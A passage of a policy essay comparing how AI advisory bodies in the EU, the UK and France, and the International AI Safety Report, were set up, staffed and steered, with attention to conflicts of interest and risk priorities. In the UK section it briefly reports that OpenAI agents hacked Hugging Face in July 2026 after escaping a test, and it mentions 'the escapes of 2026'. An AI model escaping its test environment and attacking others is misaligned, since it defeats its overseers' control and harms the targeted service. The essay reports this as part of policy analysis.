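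That probably overstates the effect of the membership rules. Academics helped to remove the long-term section in 2019, and the Commission changed its question as well as its experts. It had asked the first group about the ethics of AI in general, while the later two had to work from a law about systemic risks from the most advanced models. The 2025 call for members listed loss of control, self-replication and AI that improves itself among the subjects to be covered. It also listed discrimination and fundamental rights, so the mandate allowed for both kinds of concern, but it did ensure that the panel would include people who worried about losing control.

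The technology changed even more. When the first group finished its guidelines, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph. Progress before July 2025 could explain the code's list, but the incidents of summer 2026 cannot, because the list was already a year old. The Commission's standing ethics advisers, whom it does not choose for technical expertise in AI, also published advice on AI in November 2026. The full title of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* puts safety and security first, which is another sign that the date mattered.

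The Advisory Forum can be roughly compared with the scientific panel over the same months. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, so its make-up is close to that of the 2018 group, though it is much larger. Its members elected one chair for commercial interests and another, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, for non-commercial ones. At their November meeting they discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice, a week before the scientific panel discussed weapons and loss of control. Some of that difference comes from the Forum's mandate, which covers the whole AI Act. But the Commission convened both bodies in the same year and under the same law, so the mandate and the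 choice of members are the most likely reasons their agendas differ.

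## The United Kingdom: a government taskforce that became a safety institute

The Commission set up a new group each time it wanted advice on AI, but the British government has kept one body since 2023, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and now the AI Security Institute. It has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Unlike a committee, it has its own researchers, who test AI models and report what they find to ministers, but ministers gave it its task and chose its first leaders.

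### A chair with shares to sell

In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. According to Carter, in *Chair of UK Gov’s Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*, the money was at first for both building Britain's own capabilities in these models and safety research. By June safety was the priority. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, and the taskforce was to do research for it. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat.

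On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair, reporting to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* lists these and his industry contacts as his qualifications, but does not mention a competition or any other candidates. The taskforce was modelled on Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and had the same freedom to decide quickly.

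Other parts of government have since been more open about such choices. In 2026 Sovereign AI, another government AI unit, hired a managing partner, and its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes a five-stage competition with over 60 candidates and no ministers involved.

That spring, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI, so Sunak's government knew it was appointing a chair who took catastrophic risks seriously.

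Hogarth also owned shares in companies he would now be examining. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, decided that four of his holdings fell directly within its scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms he agreed with the department. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI firm that the department considered out of scope but that was one of the taskforce's partners by October. The sale price was what the shares had been worth when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He arranged to make no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

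Hogarth kept his job at Plural. He agreed to recuse himself from the fund's decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope and from government purchases involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to share inside information with his outside businesses.

These terms were strict, but the public could not read them in September 2023, when a House of Lords committee asked the department how it was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement, but she called it "commercially sensitive" and described it only in general terms.

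The committee questioned them both. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments and later changes in government policy, and commended him for accepting a financial loss. But the committee wanted the government to publish more about such arrangements and to confirm within six months of an appointment that they were complete.

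### The board, the staff and the partners

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of an advisory board. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Three members were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to speak about everyday uses of AI. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was a technology investor who also chaired ARIA, a government research funding agency, and was one of Sunak's representatives for the summit. Nobody on the board specialised in discrimination, employment or consumer protection.

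When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one researcher with experience in frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three to 50 in eleven weeks. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a total of 150 in its second report, at the end of October.

That measure suited a body whose job was to test the most capable models, but it also favoured people from the companies that built them and from a few non-profits that studied their dangers. Early recruits included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, followed by Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI who had led an ethics team at Twitter, joined in October.

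By then the taskforce had eleven partner organisations. ARC Evals (now METR), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research worked mainly on catastrophic risks or on models that deceive people. RAND, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits also took part. The founders of another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment to develop what the taskforce called social evaluations. So the partners also covered present harms, though with fewer people.

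### How much of Bletchley was the taskforce's doing?

The taskforce added "Frontier" to its name on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park. It said it made the change because of the risks from the most capable models, which could, for example, help with cyberattacks or biological threats.

The taskforce had several ways to influence the summit. Clifford worked on both. Officials from the taskforce and the summit team met governments from more than 30 countries beforehand. Researchers opened the first day with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Just before the summit, the government published a discussion paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, explained that the aim was to ground the discussion in evidence and show that a government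 could evaluate AI systems itself.

The taskforce did not choose the summit's subject, however. Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety before the government named Hogarth, and the announcement of his appointment made research for the summit a priority. Anyone who wanted the summit to be about discrimination or surveillance would have had to persuade Downing Street in the spring. The taskforce had much more say over the evidence that delegates saw, and one of its four demonstrations was about harm to society.

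At the Bletchley summit, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", and nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Sunak then made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

### The charge about effective altruism

Some journalists instead traced the interest in catastrophe to the influence of the technology industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think that advanced AI could be disastrous. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder. In September 2023 Politico ran a story headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak’s AI plans". Shortly before the summit The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published an investigation of the taskforce's members that attributed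 the agenda to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Byline Times published a version of the same findings in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

The ties are mostly real, but they differ a good deal from person to person.

Christiano's ties are the best documented. The government's biography of him mentions his job at OpenAI. For his other ties, The Citizens cites the relationship disclosures that Open Philanthropy published with a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. At the time, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised ARC, whose evaluation team became a taskforce partner. Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but the department did not answer.

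David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's research, had won five grants totaling about $2.3 million from funders linked to the movement. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money, which may be misleading because grants to academics normally pay for a research group. The taskforce described his group as working partly on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Those funders support this kind of work. Krueger was not on the advisory board, and he had returned to academia by February 2024.

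The main ties The Citizens found for Clifford and Bengio were to Google. Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google since 2016, but it also had a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy that Krueger had helped arrange.

Google and Open Philanthropy did not obviously want the same thing. The Citizens connected them by arguing that large companies benefit from talk of doom because it distracts people from the harm the companies already do and makes it harder for smaller rivals to compete. That is a possible motive, but the investigation gives no example of a company or funder asking to change the taskforce's agenda, or of a member changing it on their behalf.

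Some of the taskforce's partners, including the Center for AI Safety, had also taken money from Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND $25 million, according to The Daily Beast. The taskforce was publicly funded, so no philanthropist could threaten its budget.

The critics also said little about the three security officials on the board. Such officials already worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would very likely have put both near the top of the list without any influence from effective altruists. The charge of influence is plausible for loss of control, because in 2023 the specialists on that subject in and around the taskforce were largely the people the critics named, along with partners such as Apollo Research. However, nobody has shown improper influence.

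### What the defenders replied

The government's formal response was to require disclosure. Everyone the taskforce appointed had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest, and in May 2024 the government told the Lords that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, according to Computer Weekly. This is weaker than the rule for the EU's scientific panel, whose members' declarations the Commission publishes. A declaration that only an employer sees does not reassure outsiders, and that lack of reassurance had been the committee's complaint about Hogarth.

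Recusal also has limits, as Clifford's later career shows. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. The episode makes the critics' worry about a revolving door more plausible, though it isn't evidence about what he did in 2023, when he came from the investment business.

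Hogarth's best defence was that experts without ties were scarce. He wrote that his hardest problem had been persuading leading researchers to join the government, because industry salaries had risen so much. The Lords committee accepted that some conflicts were inevitable if government was to have any expertise. But if Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, almost anyone with years of experience in it would have some tie to the funder. That would excuse each appointment while supporting the critics' broader claim that one funder had a large say in which experts were available to appoint.

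Experts on bias were not as scarce. Hogarth found Chowdhury within four months, but she had left by February. He wrote that they would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could focus on her other projects.

The Lords committee warned of groupthink, by which it meant a dominant intellectual viewpoint that nobody systematically challenges. It recommended that the department bring in outside critics and appoint people to argue against its policies. "Groupthink" is a more useful word than "capture" for this problem because it does not require anyone to be corrupt, and can describe an institution full of sincere people who have read the same papers and worked at the same few places. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee also thought the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view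 of AI safety.

Its own witnesses show how poorly financial ties predict opinions. Neil Lawrence, whose title at Cambridge is DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had an obvious interest in lighter rules for the companies it funds, complained about "speculative claims of AI risk". The Citizens wanted tougher action against the technology companies, but David Sacks, who has long opposed regulating AI, later made the same accusation in the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

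The last reply is that the risks were real, and it has grown stronger with time. Onwurah's letter also asked ministers about the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI agents had carried out after escaping a test. Some critics of the movement had by then conceded part of the point. AlgorithmWatch (2025), which concentrates on present problems, said that it takes long-term risks seriously but that effective altruism and the related school of longtermism receive "outsized resources". This objection about shares of attention is harder to settle than a dispute over whether a danger exists, and the events of 2026 weaken it less.

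### From safety to security

In February 2024 the new AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun testing models from leading companies before release. It divided the work into four areas:

- misuse, meaning help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- societal impacts, such as how people are affected when they interact with AI systems
- autonomous systems, including whether models can copy themselves, deceive people or build more powerful models
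- safeguards, meaning how well a model's protections hold up when someone tries to get round them

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from Google DeepMind, became a research director, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield took charge of societal impacts.

Labour won the general election that July. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, used the Munich Security Conference to announce that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly notes that the announcement came alongside an agreement between the government and Anthropic.

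Kyle decided to rename the institute and described the decision as his own, writing "I am renaming" in a statement to both Houses (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through a competition for ways to reduce bias and its work on checking AI products. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on matters such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

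The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, as saying he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of AI. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely matched the Trump administration's argument against being risk-averse about AI. Kyle may have had Washington in mind, since the government's institute depended on American companies, but none of his public explanations mentioned it.

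Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always" had, and Hogarth agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. That is only partly true. The taskforce covered chemical, biological and cyber risks from the start, but it also demonstrated societal harm at Bletchley, hired Chowdhury to work on it and brought in partners to design social evaluations. The February 2024 plans made societal impacts a quarter of the testing programme, at least on paper.

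The change was also smaller than its critics feared. The 2024 plans had not listed bias as a separate subject of testing, so there may have been little work to stop. Research on societal impacts continued, and in 2026 the institute's website featured its large study, published in Science, of how chatbots persuade people. But Kyle's announcement ruled out the institute becoming the government's main adviser on discrimination by AI, which was a loss for people who wanted that.

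Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit. Kyle wrote that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, citing the international report of 2025. But Bengio, who chaired that report, was on the institute's advisory board, and the institute had supplied the report's secretariat. Kyle was therefore defending the institute's remit with a source closely linked to the institute.

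### Testing by invitation

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests and finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. The institute later found that leading open models, which anyone can download, had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its researchers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and several other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. It also gives grants for outside research on alignment.

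The institute has no legal power over the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on their goodwill for access to unreleased models. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the testers regained access only after 17 days. Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In the January 2026 House of Lords debate *Superintelligent AI*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that 18 months had passed without the promised consultation.

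This dependence threatens the institute's independence more than old grants to its staff do. A tester that needs permission has a reason to pick tests that companies accept and to word its results carefully. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason. But the companies already cared about the risks it tests for, and ARC Evals had checked OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to replicate themselves before the taskforce existed. Tests of, say, how the companies use copyrighted work would have been much harder to run by consent.

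On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that year, told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Minutes later his office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's two directors had written the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wanted an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Because the speech and the letter came out together, an outsider can't tell whether the institute persuaded the prime minister or supported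 what he had already decided to say.

### Founders or ministers?

Ministers made more of the decisions than critics acknowledged in 2023. Sunak chose the summit's subject before the taskforce had a chair, and his government then appointed a chair who had already written about the dangers of AI. Kyle later changed the institute's name, excluded two subjects from its work, added another and told it whose models to test.

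Yet neither Kyle nor Burnham dropped the work on biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems that act on their own. Labour ministers had inherited the institute and had little reason to protect a Conservative prime minister's project. They could have replaced its chair and turned it towards discrimination or jobs. Instead Hogarth got a new term as chair in December 2024, and two months later Kyle moved the institute further away from both subjects. Continuity among the staff may be part of the reason. Leung, who arrived from OpenAI in the first months, became the institute's chief technology officer and then also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she advises on her own institute's priorities. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to shape the government's approach.

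The institute's subjects are also close to the four risks that must be assessed under the EU's code of practice: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. A government laboratory under British ministers and a drafting process run by the Commission produced nearly the same list, which is evidence against explaining it by the type of convenor. Bengio was involved in both, so the two lists are not independent.

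Ministers' wishes better explain why the institute exists, why it sits so close to the security services and why it leaves discrimination to others. Its early interest in loss of control, which few officials had asked for in 2023, owes more to the founders' outlook. If Sunak's government had picked a chair from consumer protection, the biological and cyber testing would probably look much the same today, but the work on loss of control would probably have started later, perhaps only after the escapes of 2026.

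## France's AI commission of 2023–24

France's prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up an AI commission twelve days after Britain's taskforce added "Frontier" to its name. Both bodies worked for a prime minister and had access to the same research on the same models. But the French commission spent six months working out how France could catch up with the United States, while the British taskforce prepared demonstrations of how AI might go wrong.

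### An economic question

Borne had promised the panel on 28 August 2023 at the annual gathering of MEDEF, France's main employers' federation. Two future members of the panel, Luc Julia and Arthur Mensch, spoke there in a session with her digital minister. MEDEF's *Revivez #LaREF23* (2023) quotes Julia calling AI a toolbox and Mensch saying it could not do everything but handled text much better than people.

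The panel began as the Generative AI Committee and soon became the Artificial Intelligence Commission. The prime minister's office announced it in Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023). The members had six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy and were to help make France a leader in the AI revolution. The announcement put training and investment first, followed by rules to prevent abuses, and did not mention catastrophic risks.

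Borne chose two co-chairs, Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. Aghion is an economist who studies innovation and growth and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Bouverot chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite Paris university, and used to run the mobile phone operators' trade body. At the launch, Aghion said they would look at industrial policy and how to close the gap with American and Chinese investment.

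In February 2023, Borne's digital minister had already asked the national committee on digital ethics about the ethical questions raised by generative AI, and the committee replied that July (CNPEN 2023). The economic slant of the commission's task therefore does not mean that ministers were interested only in economics.

### The fifteen members

Borne's office described the members mostly by their jobs, which fall into five groups:

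- one economist, Aghion
- three academics and public researchers: Isabelle Ryl, who directed the Paris AI institute PRAIRIE; Gaël Varoquaux, a computer scientist; and Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor
- three people from companies that build general-purpose models: Joëlle Barral of Google, Yann LeCun of Meta, and Mensch, a founder of the French start-up Mistral
- three people from other companies: Bernard Charlès, head of the software firm Dassault Systèmes; Nozha Boujemaa of the sports retailer Decathlon; and Julia, who worked for Renault
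- five others: Bouverot; Gilles Babinet, who chaired the government's digital council; Cédric O, a consultant and former digital minister; Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist; and Martin Tisné, co-founder of the Open Government Partnership, which promotes transparency in government

Six of the French commission's fifteen members (40%) held company jobs, a slightly smaller share than business had on the European Commission's 2018 group. None of the fifteen specialised in catastrophic risk, whereas the British board included Bengio and Christiano.

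Fifteen rapporteurs did the research and drafting alongside the members. One rapporteur, Simon Bunel, had published with Aghion on automation and jobs. The commission met every Friday at the Collège de France, heard from about 600 experts and interested parties, and consulted about 7,000 people through a government app.

The final text received members' "general approval" and represents a "majority consensus". It contains no dissents, so readers cannot tell who disagreed with what. The section on method states that members sat in a personal capacity and worked independently of government and parliament. It does not mention independence from companies, list anyone's financial interests or describe any recusals.

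### €27 billion

The commission gave its report to President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) makes 25 recommendations that would cost €27 billion over five years, or 0.3% of public spending. France had spent about €3 billion over the previous eight years, according to Aghion's testimony to parliament's science office (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024), so the plan would have raised annual spending more than tenfold.

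| Purpose | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry making chips for AI | €7.7 billion |
| Digital tools and skills for public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment in digital companies | €3.6 billion |
| Health data and AI in medical care | €3 billion |
| Wider use of AI by French businesses | €2.6 billion |
| AI courses in higher education | €1.2 billion |
| Computing power | €1 billion |
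| International governance of AI | €300 million |
| Evaluating AI systems | €15 million |

The commission also wanted a "France & AI" investment fund of €10 billion, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from private investors, mainly large companies. It proposed giving a tax credit to firms that train models in French computing centres, and ending some of the approvals that researchers need before they can use health data.

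The commission recommended putting about one euro in every 1,800 of its proposed spending toward evaluation. Britain had started its taskforce with a much larger sum, though that money was not only for safety. The French commission also advised against giving one authority, such as a French "AI Safety Office", sole responsibility for applying the EU's AI Act. It argued that AI would reach every industry, so every existing regulator needed to learn to deal with it.

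### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

The commission answered this question with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." It sorted the risks into imperfections such as invented facts and bias, malicious use, and systemic risks such as the concentration of power in a few companies. It accepted that machines would gradually overtake people in many areas, but thought that no AI yet came close to threatening humanity. It considered that prospect hypothetical and did not think it could be the "alpha and omega" of French policy, but thought it justified learning to evaluate the most advanced systems.

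Those judgements were reasonable for the models of early 2024. But the commission was planning five years ahead and expected rapid progress. It could have worked out what France should do if models developed dangerous abilities in that time, but it left this almost entirely to the €15 million evaluation effort and a future international body.

The commission treated falling behind as the larger danger. Its summary warns that France must meet the challenge of AI "or risk losing control of our future". By this it meant dependence on American and Chinese technology, not the loss of control that worried the British taskforce. Its main historical example was China, whose rulers turned against foreign trade and technology in the 17th century. Chinese income per head was then 10 to 20% below that of Britain or France, and by 1900 it was about a tenth of theirs. Aghion also told parliament that countries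 that had stayed out of past technological revolutions ended up poorer and under foreign domination.

The commission did not set out a matching case against going too fast. It cited a poll in which 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, but used it as evidence of how people feel about new technology rather than presenting a pause as an option to consider.

The commission also based its estimate of the gains on history. If AI raised productivity as much as digital technology did in the US around 2000, or as electricity did in 1920s Europe, French GDP would be €250 billion to €420 billion higher after ten years. These figures are analogies more than forecasts, and the commission admitted that some people would find them too optimistic.

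### Jobs and open models

The commission did its own research on jobs, comparing 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment grew faster at the firms that adopted AI, mostly through new hiring, although those that used it for administration or marketing cut jobs in those areas. The commission concluded that AI would have a positive effect on employment overall and could directly replace only about 5% of jobs.

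The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The firms had adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and the commission acknowledged that some of their growth may have come from taking business from competitors. The 5% figure matches an estimate by the International Labour Organization. The commission also reported International Monetary Fund work that implied about 30%, but left that figure out of its headline answer.

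The commission found that open models posed no significant extra risk compared with closed ones. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and made fake sexual images easier to create. But it pointed out that models with these abilities were already on the internet, so restricting new ones would change little. It also argued that openness lets outsiders check models and helps new companies enter the market.

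The argument about existing models does not cover later ones with more dangerous abilities, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This omission looks worse now than it did at the time, given the AI Security Institute's later finding on how closely open models follow closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Did the companies write it?

The commission is open to the charge of conflict of interest. Its members included LeCun of Meta and Mensch of Mistral. Both companies released open models, and the commission endorsed such models and asked for public money for French AI firms. O's position was the most awkward, because he held shares in Mistral and advised it while he sat on the commission. During the same months, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, a position Mistral shared. Corporate Europe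 Observatory, the campaign group that later attacked the companies' role in the EU's code of practice, criticised O's lobbying.

But the report does not seem to represent the industry as a whole. It names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that could block competition, questions large firms' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls for tougher competition law. It also proposes that companies investing in computing power give 1% of it to developing countries, and that a new World AI Organisation set binding standards. Google had a member on the commission but got little from it. Mistral did much better, but the French state shared its interests because it wanted a national champion.

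One reply from the commission's defenders is that Borne asked for a plan to put France at the forefront of AI, so nobody should expect a long study of extinction risk. This defends the budget well, but it defends the conclusions on catastrophic risk and open models less well, since the commission chose to judge both.

The other explanation is that the sceptics meant what they said. LeCun had argued for years that language models were a poor route to human-level intelligence, a view that did not help Meta sell them. Julia had published a book in 2019 called *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). There is little reason to doubt that both men were sincere. But a prime minister who appoints two sincere sceptics and nobody who disagrees with them will get a sceptical report, even if everyone involved is honest.

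### The Paris summit

France had agreed at Bletchley to host a later summit, and the commission suggested an agenda for it in its report. It complained that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British meeting, and said France had also tried to draw attention to the benefits of AI. It proposed founding the World AI Organisation at the summit, along with work on AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, and safety.

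Macron then made Bouverot his special envoy for organising the meeting, a role she discussed with deputies in the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris*. Delegates met on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the "AI Action Summit", a change of name from Bletchley's "AI Safety Summit". Its five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was one of several subjects under trust.

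Some of the summit's results also followed the commission's plan. The commission had recommended an international fund for public interest AI with about €500 million a year. At the summit, Tisné helped to launch Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. He also announced a third phase of the national AI strategy, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office. But the summit did not create a World AI Organisation.

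Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The French had prepared the agenda during 2024, and Donald Trump had been back in office for only three weeks, so the change of government in Washington cannot explain it. That change probably does explain why so few people at the summit argued for returning to the Bletchley approach.

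France created INESIA, a counterpart to the British institute, just before the summit. It is a network of existing public laboratories and agencies with no legal status of its own, which fits the commission's preference for spreading expertise around.

Bouverot remained an adviser afterwards and now co-chairs the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, a government advisory council. Its members include Antonin Bergeaud, the economist whose study of occupations exposed to AI the commission used in its chapter on jobs.

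### Members, mandate or industrial policy

The type of convenor explains very little here, because a prime minister set up both bodies. The date and the published evidence were also nearly the same.

The French government had already announced the second phase of its AI strategy in late 2021, and the Cour des comptes reports that the phase's central aim was to spread AI through the economy. Borne's question continued that industrial policy, and she probably would not have asked a panel whether France should slow down. Britain's AI funding had also been intended partly to build national capabilities until Sunak changed the priority. He had less to lose, since Britain's leading AI company, DeepMind, already belonged to Google.

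Advice from other French bodies helps separate the influence of the national outlook from that of the commission's members. In late 2024 parliament's science office, OPECST, published a report on generative AI by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, who come from the far-right National Rally, the conservative Republicans and the Socialists. Five of its 18 recommendations were for the Paris summit. According to OPECST, when they presented the report they quoted Marie Curie's line that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. No company had a seat in that process, yet the three parliamentarians' attitude to fear was close to the commission's. This suggests that a French panel without LeCun or Mensch would still have been fairly calm about AI risk.

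A commission convened by another institution would not necessarily have had the same priorities. In January 2024 the CSNP, a standing body of parliamentarians and outside experts, published *Pour mieux encadrer l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, which discussed how to regulate AI better and warned of major effects on society and democracy. The ethics committee, the CSNP and the commission all advised on AI within about eight months, and each gave advice that fit the question it was considering.

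Industrial policy therefore explains most of the difference from Britain, since it shaped both the commission's question and the choice of its members. The members mattered most in the few pages on extinction and open models, where the mandate left them free to reach their own view. Those pages describe the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the footnote cites an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The error suggests that none of the commission's fifteen members and fifteen rapporteurs worked on catastrophic risk, since anyone who did would have spotted it.

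## The International AI Safety Report

France's AI commission complained that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley, but the summit also led the British government to commission a "state of the science" report on advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. It asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, before a summit in Delhi.

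Britain chose the report's chair, employs most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Yet some 30 countries nominate people to advise on the report, and the scientists who write it have full discretion over its content. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) fairly describes it as both "global" and a "U.K. government report".

### The chair's final say

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 short paragraphs. The government published them on 1 February 2024, the day it presented the advisory panel. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* names the IPCC as an inspiration, but this report has no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. The work goes roughly in this order:

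1. The chair decides the scope, with advice from the panel.
2. The chair picks the writers, who should come from a range of backgrounds. The secretariat handles the recruitment and suggests names.
3. The chair also picks senior advisers to guide the writers.
4. The panel meets at least twice, with Bengio in the chair, and comments on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
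5. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides.
6. The panel sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The secretariat also has power over the report, though less obviously than the chair. British officials advise on who should write it, and they handle the comments of every other government's nominee. Bengio wrote that it mattered to him that the government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence", and there is no public sign that officials interfered. The other staff come from Mila, Bengio's institute, which supplied two of the secretariat's ten members in 2025 and five of fourteen in 2026.

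Accounts differ on who made the rules. Pouget and colleagues, in their August 2024 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, wrote that Britain had set them unilaterally. The UK government (2025) wrote that the chair and the panel had agreed on them. Both accounts could be true if Britain drafted the text and members accepted it when they joined. The rules covered only the first two publications and required a review before any more. In July 2025 the government's website still pointed readers to the original document, so the best public account of how the team made the 2026 edition is the short one in that edition.

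The rules also call for openness about contributors' interests. Each edition lists the contributors' employers and notes some job changes, such as the senior adviser Pascale Fung's move to Meta. The interim version put an asterisk beside every source published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. These measures help, but a list of employers reveals much less than the declarations the European Commission publishes for its panel.

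### Who may comment

Bengio excluded companies from the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. He took comments from a handful of organisations, all based in Britain. The panel still included a company executive, because each country chose its own nominee and Japan had chosen Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer.

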